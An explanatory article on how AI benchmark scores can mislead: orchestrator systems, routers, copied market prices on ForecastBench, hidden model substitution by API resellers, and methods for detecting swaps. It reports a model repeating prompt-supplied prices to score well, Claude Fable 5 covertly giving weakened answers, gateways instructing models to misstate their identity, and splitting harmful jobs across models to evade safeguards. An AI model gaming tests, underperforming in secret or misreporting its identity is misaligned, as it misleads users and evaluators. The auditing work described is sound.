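| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 84.8% | 2.7 |
| RLPR (general reasoning) | 44.8% | GPT-5, 42.2% | 2.6 |
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 93.3% | GPT-5, 90.8% | 2.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 83.9% | GPT-5, 82.9% | 1.0 |
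| MMLU (general knowledge) | 94.1% | GPT-5, 93.5% | 0.6 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 99.4% | GPT-5, 99.0% | 0.4 |
| BigCodeBench (programming tasks) | 37.9% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 37.5% | 0.4 |

On GPQA-Diamond, the margin is about five of the 198 questions. Across all seven benchmarks, the Conductor averages 77.3% and GPT-5 74.8%. Someone who used Gemini for GPQA-Diamond and BigCodeBench and GPT-5 for the rest would average 75.8%, closing 1 point of the Conductor's 2.5-point lead over GPT-5.

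Nielsen and colleagues also tried to separate the Conductor's contribution from its workers'. When every worker was GPT-5, the system scored 82.6% on GPQA-Diamond, barely above GPT-5 alone (82.3%), so the full system's lead on that test came from access to other models. On AIME25, the GPT-5-only version did as well as the full system, so the gain came from using GPT-5 in several steps.

They then gave the Conductor's job to Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training and with only the three commercial models as workers. It scored 87.6% on GPQA-Diamond, matching the trained Conductor, but only 70.3% on LiveCodeBench. GPT-5 in that job scored 67.4% on LiveCodeBench, well below the 82.9% it scores alone. Poor coordination can therefore waste a strong worker's ability, and learning to avoid this is a real achievement of the Conductor's training.

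The Conductor uses about three calls per question, so comparing it with a single call to GPT-5 is a little unfair, but extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain its lead. In a test with short answers and minimal reasoning, it averaged 72.4% on four benchmarks. GPT-5 averaged 64.5% with up to five attempts to revise its answers, and Gemini averaged 67.6% when allowed answers five times as long.

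### Fugu and its moving baselines

In June 2026, Sakana AI released Fugu, a commercial product based on this research. The launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, describes it as a multi-agent system that "behaves like a single model", because customers send every request to one address and get one answer back.

The standard version is a router that picks one worker at each turn without writing any text. A small added layer uses the router's internal state to score each worker. Fugu-Ultra writes plans like the Conductor's, for a pool that includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

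Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) compares Fugu-Ultra with these three models on 11 benchmarks. Sakana AI measured Fugu-Ultra itself, but took most of the other scores from the models' makers, public leaderboards or two testing firms, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis:

| Benchmark | Fugu-Ultra | Best of the three | Margin | Who measured the three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 93.2 | 88.5 | +4.7 | Vals AI |
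| SWE-Bench Pro | 73.7 | 69.2 | +4.5 | Their makers |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.1 | 78.2 | +3.9 | Their makers or the benchmark's leaderboard |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 90.8 | 88.4 | +2.4 | Sakana AI |
| CharXiv Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.2 | +2.4 | Their makers; Sakana AI for Opus 4.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 95.5 | 94.3 | +1.2 | Their makers |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 50.0 | 49.8 | +0.2 | Their makers or Artificial Analysis |
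| τ³ Banking | 20.6 | 20.6 | 0 | The benchmark's leaderboard |
| SciCode | 58.7 | 58.9 | −0.2 | Artificial Analysis |
| Long Context Reasoning | 73.3 | 74.3 | −1.0 | Artificial Analysis |
| MRCRv2 | 93.6 | 94.8 | −1.2 | Their makers |

The standard version's results vary more. It scored 59.0 on SWE-Bench Pro, ten points below Opus 4.8, but beat all three models on SciCode.

The largest margin in the table is also the most doubtful. Sakana AI's April 2026 announcement of the test version, *Sakana Fugu*, listed the same 93.2 for Fugu-Ultra on LiveCodeBench, but the best individual model scored 92.4. The margin grew from 0.8 to 4.7 points because the comparison scores fell, even though two of the three models were newer. Gemini 3.1, which appears in both tables, dropped from 90.3 to 88.5. A change in how the test was run is a more likely explanation than a decline in the models. For the June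 comparison, Sakana AI fixed a fault in its own test software that could reject correct programs, while the other models' scores came from a separate run by Vals AI.

Running every system in the same set-up gives a fairer comparison. Sakana AI did this with AutoResearch, in which an agent carries out 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra's final error averaged 0.9774 over three runs, against 0.9781 for the best single model, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Fugu-Ultra had a clear lead in writing programs to work out the reading order of old Japanese letters, whose characters are scattered across the page. It scored 0.776 out of 1 on 25 pages, against 0.642 for the best single model.

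### Calculating what a router adds

Suppose model A gets 80% of a test right, model B gets 75%, and both are right on 65%. Then only A is right on 15% of the questions, only B on 10%, and neither on the remaining 10%. A perfect router, which picks a model that answers the question correctly whenever there is one, would score 65 + 15 + 10 = 90%.

A user without a router can already get 80% by always asking A, so a router can add at most 10 points. One that scores 84% has captured

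(*S*_router − *S*_best) / (*S*_perfect − *S*_best) = (84 − 80) / (90 − 80) = 40%

of the possible gain. A router that always picks A scores 80% and has added nothing, although its score looks respectable. One that picks at random scores 77.5%, which gives −25%.

The possible gain from routing depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap. If A and B were both right on 74% of the questions, a perfect router would score only 81%, so building one would gain little.

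*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives real numbers for this calculation. Four models proposed answers and voted on them until they agreed, and the winning model then wrote the final answer. On GPQA-Diamond, the group scored 87.4% and the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 85.9%. At least one of the four models answered correctly on 95.5% of the questions, so the group achieved about 16% of the possible gain over Gemini, or three questions out of 19. The group's score did not differ significantly from that of any of its three strongest members. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, the group did slightly worse than Gemini alone.

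The perfect router's score can be an unrealistic target because it includes lucky guesses, which no router could identify. If 20 models guessed blindly on a question with four options, the chance that at least one would be right is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or about 99.7%.

An orchestrator, however, can sometimes outperform the perfect router by combining answers that are each partly wrong. Sakana AI describes a question about the computer game *Heroes of Might & Magic III* on which Gemini got a statistic wrong and GPT misapplied a rule. Fugu-Ultra prompted a second copy of Gemini to compare the two attempts, and this copy combined the correct parts.

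### Routers that fail to beat one good model

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routers using more than 400,000 answers from 33 models. The study compared each router with random choice, the best single model and a perfect router. It picked the best single model after the results were known, which gives that model a slight advantage because a real user has to choose in advance.

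GPT-5 was the best single model among 13 leading models. The most successful routers improved on its average accuracy by up to 4% in relative terms, so a score of 60% would rise to 62.4%. Several routers failed to beat GPT-5. The commercial service OpenRouter did 24.7% worse, but it chose from its own pool of models, so the result may reflect that pool as well as its choices.

A router can also save money. The best one matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. The formula above doesn't count that saving, so a router built to save money also needs to be compared on cost.

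Li and colleagues also tested routers on 20 small models of similar size. The leading routers performed about equally well and came close to the result of using the best model for each dataset. This suggests that they mostly learn broad rules, such as sending mathematics to one model and programming to another. They were much weaker on questions that few models could answer. When at most three of the 20 models were right, two of the leading routers picked a correct one only 24.6% and 23.2% of the time, compared with at most 15% for random choice.

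### Repeating the market price

In forecasting, the examiner sometimes supplies the expert's answer along with the question. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI systems for the probability of future events. Half of its questions come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. For one of its leaderboards, the prompt includes the site's current forecast or market price, which is usually quite accurate.

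The benchmark uses the Brier score:

(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 outscored the other models, including several newer ones, on market questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, found that it was mostly repeating the market prices in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It gave exactly the same number on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. They concluded that its score on these questions revealed little about its forecasting ability.

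Subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's removes the credit for copying. Suppose the market price implies an 80% chance and the event happens. The market and a model that copies it both score 0.04, so the copier's difference is zero. A model that forecasts 90% scores 0.01 and beats the market by 0.03. If the event doesn't happen, that model scores 0.81 against the market's 0.64 and loses by 0.17. When the true probability is 80%, the 90% forecast does worse on average, so a model gains on average by departing from the price only if it has information the price doesn't reflect.

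ForecastBench already makes this subtraction on the leaderboard where models see prices, but then converts the result to an index on which always forecasting 50% scores about 50. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum analysis, that copying the price from the prompt would score 70.9 on that index. In August 2026, 204 of the leaderboard's 273 entries scored no higher than that.

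ForecastBench also runs its own test models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. According to Dominus, their median index was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Nearly all of their apparent skill therefore came from the price, and they would have done even better by repeating it exactly.

Dominus also compared 527 entries directly with the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The test used the market price on the day forecasts were due, about ten days after the price the forecasters were shown, although Dominus presents the result as a failure to beat the price they were shown. The comparison of index scores is fairer, because even an entry that copied the older price exactly would tend to do worse than the newer price.

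The copier's score also provides a baseline for a dispute about human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all dated from 2024. On market questions in August, the best-known AI entry, Cassi, had an index of 76.6 and the superforecasters had 75.6. The superforecasters had seen the market prices too. They beat the copier by 4.7 points, and Cassi beat it by 5.7.

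Scoring against the market doesn't distinguish a copier from a forecaster who works out the same probability independently, because both get zero. The method measures what someone adds to the market, which is useful to a customer who can already see the price. Measuring a model's own forecasting skill requires keeping the price from it. ForecastBench has a separate leaderboard for models that aren't given prices or outside tools, but Bastani and colleagues warn that more capable models could look for prediction markets without anyone suggesting it.

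### The whole system or the named model

The case for scoring the whole system is that people use it as a whole. A customer who pays for Fugu-Ultra gets its answers, whichever model wrote them, and might reasonably care only about their quality and price. Sakana AI argues that capability belongs partly to the scaffold through which a model acts. The Conductor's results support this, since the same workers did much better on LiveCodeBench under a trained coordinator than under an untrained one. Isolating a single model can also be artificial. Li and colleagues point out that GPT-5 uses routing in OpenAI's product, so even a familiar model name may refer to several models.

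The case for scoring the model alone is that readers tend to credit the model named on the leaderboard. The Conductor, a 7-billion-parameter model, scores 87.5% on GPQA-Diamond only when it can call much larger models, so someone who ran it alone would not get that score. The score would also mislead researchers who want to know whether small models are improving, because it could rise whenever another company released a better worker model.

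A system can also change while keeping its name. Sakana AI says it updates Fugu's pool and retrains its coordinators as new models appear, and that its published results date from June 2026. Customers of the standard version can exclude particular models, so two customers may be using different systems under the same name. Sakana discloses these changes, unlike a seller who secretly switches to a cheaper model, but they make an old score a poor guide to the current product.

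Both scores are worth publishing because they measure different things. A system's score is much easier to interpret if its makers also list the models in the pool, give the date, and report the best model's score from the same test set-up. ForecastBench's two leaderboards come close to this. But Dominus reports that the institute plans to retire the leaderboard for models working alone, which would make it harder to see what the market price and other help contribute.

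In safety testing, a model's score alone can understate the risk. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2024 that people can misuse combinations of models that each seem safe. A strong model with good safeguards may refuse a harmful job but still do difficult parts of it that look innocent. A weak model without safeguards can divide up the job and do the parts the strong model would refuse, so the two together can complete a job that neither would complete alone.

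The Conductor shows that a small model can learn, at modest expense, to divide work among stronger ones. Nielsen and colleagues trained it on ordinary academic problems, so their results don't show how well it would handle a harmful job. But each worker is given only its own instruction and the earlier answers that the plan allows. A company running one of the workers could therefore receive a harmless-looking fragment and have no way of knowing what the rest of the job was for.

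An evaluator who wants to know what a weak model could help someone do should test it with the strong models its users can reach. The weak model's score on its own is still useful, because it indicates what the model could do if the companies behind the stronger models cut off access.

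## Hidden substitution behind an API

Sakana AI tells Fugu's customers that other companies' models write many of the answers. A reseller can secretly do something similar by advertising one model and sending customers' questions to another.

### How a request reaches a model

A request to an API contains the customer's question and the name of a model, such as "gpt-5". Many developers send their requests to a gateway, a service that passes them on to several companies' models. A request then takes this route:

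1. The customer's program opens an encrypted connection to the gateway and sends the request.
2. The gateway decrypts the request and looks up which company's server should handle that model name.
3. The gateway opens a second encrypted connection, to that server, and forwards the request.
4. The server answers, and the gateway passes the answer back to the customer.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that the request and the answer are both in plain text inside the gateway. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or changing them, but it doesn't restrict the gateway, which sits between two separate connections as a phishing site does in a login relay.

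The easiest place to swap the model is the lookup in step 2. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway where administrators can edit the table that links model names to servers, so engineers don't have to update the software for every new model. A dishonest operator could use a similar table to point "gpt-5" at a cheap model, and the customer's program would run as before.

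Asking the model for its name is a poor check, because a gateway can add hidden instructions that make the model give a false one. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, list other things a gateway can do without the user's knowledge, such as dropping the early part of a long conversation or overstating the bill. They audited ten commercial gateways and found undisclosed model substitutions, lost context and charges that differed from the advertised prices.

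A gateway can also replace the model only some of the time. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe the customer's answers as a mixture:

*Q* = (1 − *ε*) × *P* + *ε* × *R*

Here *P* is the distribution of answers from the advertised model, *R* is the distribution from the substitute, and *ε* is the share of requests that go to the substitute. If the advertised model scores 90% on a test and the substitute scores 50%, diverting one request in ten lowers the expected score to 86%, a drop that a customer could easily attribute to chance.

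### Price, regional blocks and capacity

Most gateways have ordinary uses. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) mentions managing access keys, cutting costs and switching to another model when one fails.

People also use shadow APIs when they can't easily buy access from a model's maker. Pixel Magazine's *Mercado cinzento na China vende Claude a 10% do preço oficial* (2026) summarises research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab on "transfer stations", which give customers in China access to Anthropic's Claude despite the company's regional block. The customer pays about a tenth of the official price, in yuan, through WeChat or Alipay. A server outside China forwards the request to Anthropic and returns the answer.

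The ten cheapest services that Lenhard (2026) tracked in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* charged 94–98% less than the official price. Resellers can make such low prices profitable by serving a cheaper model, but the discount alone doesn't prove that they do, because they have other ways to get cheap access. Qian describes brokers who create accounts in bulk, and people in the trade also exploit academic discounts.

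A gateway may also lack enough access to the advertised model at busy times, and send some requests to another model to avoid delays and error messages. The customer may prefer this to getting no answer, but can't make that choice without knowing about the switch.

### The CISPA audit

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a German research institute, is the most detailed study of this market. It counted a service as a shadow API only if the service sold access through its own accounts, bypassed regional restrictions and didn't document where requests went.

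The researchers began with papers from two major AI conferences in 2024. Of 2,113 papers with public code, 92 used language models through APIs, and 21 of those called a shadow API. The researchers then searched other public code for the same web addresses and eventually found 17 shadow APIs used in 187 papers, 116 of which had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services. Four services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

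The team tested three popular services, which it called A, E and H. Each sold the same eight models, giving 24 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model on one service. A fingerprinting program compared each endpoint's replies with those of known models and picked the closest match. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised:

| Model advertised | Service | Closest match | Compared with the advertised model |
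|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A, E | GLM-4-9B | Much weaker |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B | Weaker |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B | Weaker |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A, H | DeepSeek-Chat | Doesn't reason at length |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Another version |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | A, E | Gemini-2.5-flash | Newer |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o | Stronger |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 | Stronger |

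Another three endpoints matched the right model, but less closely than they should have.

Only six of the 11 mismatches look like downgrades, and four point to a newer or stronger model. A seller has little reason to give GPT-5 to someone who paid for GPT-5-mini, so the program may have confused two closely related models. Service A, however, could afford to serve a newer Gemini model, since it charged about seven times the official price for Gemini-2.0-flash.

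The researchers checked the program on six endpoints of their own, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. It wrongly flagged the advertised models 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. With a 3% false alarm rate, checking 24 endpoints that all served the advertised model would produce less than one false alarm on average. But the check covered only three pairs of models, and the program may make more mistakes with others.

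### When fingerprints and scores disagree

The audit's most striking drop in accuracy was on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API but about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. On a legal test, it scored 40 to 43 points lower through the shadow APIs than through Google's.

Yet all three endpoints passed the fingerprint check as Gemini-2.5-flash, so the drop isn't good evidence that the services had swapped the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. But in a second statistical test, they found no difference between these endpoints and Google's on competition mathematics, where a loss of reasoning should do the most damage. However, this test missed nearly one in five substitutes when they checked it.

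The three services' MedQA answers also matched those from Google's API at almost identical rates, between 49.57% and 49.65%. That suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or some feature of how the services handled the researchers' requests. Zhang and colleagues say that performance alone can't establish the cause.

The program identified the GPT-5 endpoints on services A and E as GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but they scored only about 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on the same kind of competition mathematics. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the size of GLM-4-9B, it solved 3.33% of those problems. GPT-5 solved about 90% in the Conductor study. A model much stronger than GLM-4-9B therefore probably answered the mathematics questions. Either the program named the wrong model, or the services sent different requests to different models.

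A benchmark can also miss a real swap. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93%, close to the official GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%. The gap was wider in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44%. The researchers also found no relationship between an endpoint's price and how much accuracy it lost. Service H charged 9% more than OpenAI for the "GPT-4o-mini" that matched Qwen2.5-7B.

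Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports the conclusion that a service substituted a model but doesn't prove it, and doesn't show whether the operator meant to deceive anyone. They tested the three services between September and December 2025, and an endpoint that passed could have switched models afterward. Their results don't cover the other 14 services.

### Results under the wrong name

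Readers of a paper that reports GPT-5's score assume that GPT-5 produced the answers. If the researchers used a shadow API, neither they nor their readers can be sure that it did. A new method may appear to beat GPT-5 when it has beaten a much smaller model.

The audit doesn't show that 187 papers are wrong. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat those papers' experiments, and they don't treat using a shadow API as misconduct. Some of the services may have forwarded every request to the model they claimed to offer. But nobody can test a service that has closed, and a later test of a surviving service can't establish which model it served a year earlier.

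Safety research has the same problem. The CISPA team sent harmful requests in disguised forms and scored the replies from 0 to 1, with 1 being the most harmful. When the disguise reversed the characters in a sentence, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 and the shadow versions scored about 0.67. Someone who tested only a shadow version would think Google's model was considerably safer than it is.

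Errors can also go the other way. With another disguise, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through service A and 0.02 through OpenAI. Both scores are very low, but a paper that used service A could truthfully report that the attack was twice as effective as it is through OpenAI, and other researchers could not reproduce that result on the official model.

Zhang and colleagues recommend using the official API where possible. Otherwise, they want researchers to publish the web address, model version and dates of use, keep the raw replies, and repeat identity checks throughout the experiment. Those records would let other people look for a swap later, though they wouldn't prevent one.

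### Reflection 70B

Substitution can also make a weak or unfinished model look strong. In early September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the world's best open-source model. He said it was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained to check and correct its own answers.

The published model didn't perform as advertised. On 7 September the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that it had scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and well below Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer blamed a fault in the upload. The firm then got access to a private API and saw better results, though still not as good as Shumer's. According to VentureBeat (2024), the firm said it couldn't verify "exactly what we were testing".

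The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports that the new files released next also did much worse than the private API. Meanwhile, users found signs that the API was passing some questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some replies identified the model as Claude, while others left out the word "Claude", as if a filter had removed it. If the users were right, the API was a relayer, and Artificial Analysis had unknowingly tested Claude on at least some of its questions.

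Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied training data and ran the API, denied using any other company's model. His post-mortem came out about a month after the launch, along with the model, its training data and the code for testing it. According to VentureBeat's (2024) report on the post-mortem, a bug in the scoring code had inflated some results. Correcting it lowered the score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, from 79.7% to 70.8%, though two of the six scores rose slightly. Chaudhary had reproduced some of the odd references to Claude, but again denied that the API had called Claude or filtered words.

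A model can call itself Claude without any relay, for instance if its training data includes text that Claude wrote. Critics replied that Chaudhary could have used the month to train a new model that behaved the same way. Neither argument settles the matter, because the files released in October can't show what Glaive's servers were running in September.

The scoring bug could explain why the announced results were too high, but it doesn't explain why the private API did better than the published files when Artificial Analysis tested both. The published accounts never established which model had answered Artificial Analysis's questions through the private API. A log of the requests that Glaive's servers sent to other companies might have shown this, as might Anthropic's own records.

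Most readers first heard about the scores from people who hadn't checked them. VentureBeat later said it had accepted Shumer's figures because it lacked the time and resources to run its own tests.

### Scores for versions that customers can't use

A company may test one version of a model and sell another. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's results by publishing scores from an internal version instead of the public one. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. His admission undermines Meta's denial but doesn't establish exactly what the company did.

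Forlini mainly covers the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within hours, OpenAI changed several scores in its announcement, including raising the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an internal cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said the higher score came from a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy, and that it was looking into restoring the lower one.

The name on that score was correct, but nobody outside the company could have got the same performance. The change made OpenAI's old model look better, which didn't help it sell the new one. The announcement warned that its scores were the maximum at any effort level, so readers had some notice that ordinary use might give worse results.

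### When the maker reroutes a request

Anthropic openly sends some requests for one model to another. It released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with automatic checks for requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered requests that failed the checks. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. API customers get a refusal unless they have chosen to let an Opus model answer instead.

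Even declared rerouting caused trouble for evaluators. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log instead of in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

The testing firm Vals AI published two sets of results for Fable 5, one in which Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused and one in which refusals counted as failures. On GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the scores were 93.18% and 55.56%, so Opus 4.8 earned about 38 of the 93 points. The higher score is useful to someone who has the fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on, and the lower one to someone who doesn't. Neither measures how well Fable 5 would have answered the questions it refused.

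Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the results by which models had done the work. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those that involved Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

These scores also go out of date even when the model's name stays the same. Anthropic has since retrained its biology check to block fewer harmless requests, and by autumn 2026 the company was sending blocked biology questions to Opus 5. Someone repeating a test from June could get a different score because a different mix of models would be answering.

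Under another restriction, Fable 5 originally gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling users. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page technical report but reversed the policy within about a day of the launch, after researchers complained. The company said it would make the restriction visible.

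Fable 5 itself wrote the weakened answers, so this was not a substitution, and a check of the model's identity might well have passed. Anthropic estimated that the policy affected only 0.03% of requests. But such requests would have been far more common in any test of whether the model could help build advanced AI, and the examiner would have recorded the weakened answers as the model's best.

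## Identifying a model from its output

A customer who suspects a swap usually has only the text of the replies as evidence. Language models use certain phrases often, refuse requests in characteristic ways and, when told to pick a number at random, keep picking the same few. An auditor can compare these patterns in a service's replies with those of the model it advertises.

A test that identifies a model from its output can flag an honest service as dishonest, which is a false alarm, or fail to flag a dishonest one, which is a miss. The test's power is the share of dishonest services it catches. Auditors usually fix the false-alarm rate first, often at 5%, and then work out how many questions they need for adequate power.

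### Eight questions and a classifier

In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) identify a model from its answers to eight questions. They looked for questions whose answers differ between models but stay much the same for any one model, whatever hidden instructions an app has given it. They collected about 50 candidates, including "Who created you?", harmful requests, moral questions with an obvious answer, and sentences that switch between languages. A search program then picked the eight that worked best together.

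A model's false answers can be as useful for identifying it as true ones. The open model SOLAR produced text identifying itself as GPT-3, probably because its training data included text from OpenAI's models. A classifier can use that claim to recognize SOLAR if it appears consistently in SOLAR's output and in that of few other models.

An audit with LLMmap has three steps:

1. The auditor sends the eight questions and collects the answers.
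2. A standard program turns each question and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning.
3. A small neural network combines the eight pairs and names the most likely model.

Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on simulated apps, which combined 42 models with different settings and hidden instructions. It named the right model more than 95% of the time, which is impressive for eight questions. But at 95% accuracy, it would still misidentify the model behind about five in every 100 honest services.

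A second version gives each model a signature of 384 numbers and looks for the closest signature in a database, so the auditor can add a new model without retraining the network. The closest match may still be a poor one, particularly if somebody has modified the model. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran LLMmap on 22 models derived from others, and LLMmap ranked the true parent first in only 5 cases and among the top three in 11.

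### Comparing two sets of replies

An auditor who only wants to know whether a service matches the advertised model doesn't need to name the substitute. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the replies are within each set and between the two sets:

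MMD² = (average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of replies, one from each source. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If the two sources are identical, replies from different sets are, on average, as similar as replies from the same set, and MMD² is about zero.

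Suppose the claimed model answers a one-word question with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, while the substitute answers "yes" 40% of the time and "no" 60% of the time. Two replies from the claimed model agree with probability 0.82, two from the substitute with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.42. MMD² is therefore 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.42 = 0.50.

Even when the models are the same, real samples give a value above or below zero by chance, so the auditor randomly reshuffles all the replies into two new sets, recalculates MMD² and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the sources differ. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, and the CISPA auditors, Zhang and colleagues, warn against treating a pass as proof of honest service.

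Compressed copies of a model are hard to detect with the two-sample test. Cai and colleagues tried it on models whose makers had stored the weights with less precision, a common way to cut costs. With the smaller models, the test detected the compressed copy less than 20% of the time, even when every reply came from that copy. It did better with larger models, but when only 20% of the replies came from the compressed copy, its detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

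Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell compressed models from the originals, using 10,000 replies from each version. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Classifiers of this kind can tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in one family with about 80% accuracy. A customer who paid for the full version and received a compressed one didn't get what they paid for, but they may not lose much performance. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%.

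An auditor can't identify a model simply by looking for identical text. Cai and colleagues switched off random sampling and sent 100 prompts to several providers and to their own copies of the same models. The providers' outputs never exactly matched those of the local copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

### When only some requests go elsewhere

A provider can hide a substitute model by using it for only a share ρ of requests. The auditor then sees the mixture (1 − ρ) × claimed + ρ × substitute, which is the one described earlier for gateways with ρ in place of ε.

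With the same "yes" or "no" question, a complete swap (ρ = 1) lowers the rate of "yes" from 90% to 40%. About four queries are enough to detect this. An auditor who reports a swap when at least two of the four answers are "no" catches a real swap 82% of the time and accuses an honest service 5.2% of the time.

If the provider diverts one request in ten, the rate of "yes" falls only to 85%. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the auditor needs approximately

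*n* = (1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15))² / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 250

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%. At one request in a hundred, the same formula gives about 22,600 queries. The number of queries needed grows roughly as 1/ρ² because the difference the auditor is looking for shrinks in proportion to ρ, while the random error in a measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of queries. MMD² shrinks in proportion to ρ², so in the example it falls from 0.50 to 0.005 when ρ falls from 1 to 0.1.

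Some replies are much better evidence than others. Suppose the substitute gives a particular reply half the time and the claimed model almost never gives it. If the substitute answers a fraction ρ = 0.1 of queries, the reply turns up in 5% of them, so 32 queries have an 81% chance of producing at least one. With ρ = 0.01, the auditor needs about 320 queries for the same chance, which is ten times as many rather than a hundred, because the number needed grows as 1/ρ. But for a single such reply to be convincing, with false alarms below 5% over 32 queries, the claimed model must give it less than about once in 640 queries.

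### How surprising a reply is

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for individual replies that the claimed model would hardly ever write. The auditor runs a copy of that model and checks the probability it assigns to each token of the service's reply. The service has to supply only text, but the auditor needs the claimed model's weights, so the method doesn't work for closed models such as GPT or Claude.

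The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. A token with a probability of 90% has a surprise of 0.1, and one with a probability of 10% has a surprise of 2.3. The auditor adds up the surprise over the whole reply and compares it with what the model's own writing would produce:

*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If the claimed model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10% at each step, its 20-token replies will contain two of the less likely tokens on average. A 20-token reply with eight has a *z* of about 4.5, so another model probably wrote it.

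Honest providers also change how surprising a model's text is. They may adjust the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, or discourage it from repeating itself. Such changes affect nearly all the replies, whereas partial routing adds a few very odd ones. API-TAIL therefore works in this order:

1. The auditor collects one reply to each of, say, 200 ordinary prompts.
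2. The auditor tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and picks the one at which the *z* scores add up to nearly zero.
3. At that temperature, the auditor counts the replies with a *z* above 3.
4. If the count exceeds a threshold, the auditor flags the service.

To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues generated replies from the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and chose a count that no configuration would exceed more than 5% of the time. The thresholds ranged from five to eight odd replies out of 200.

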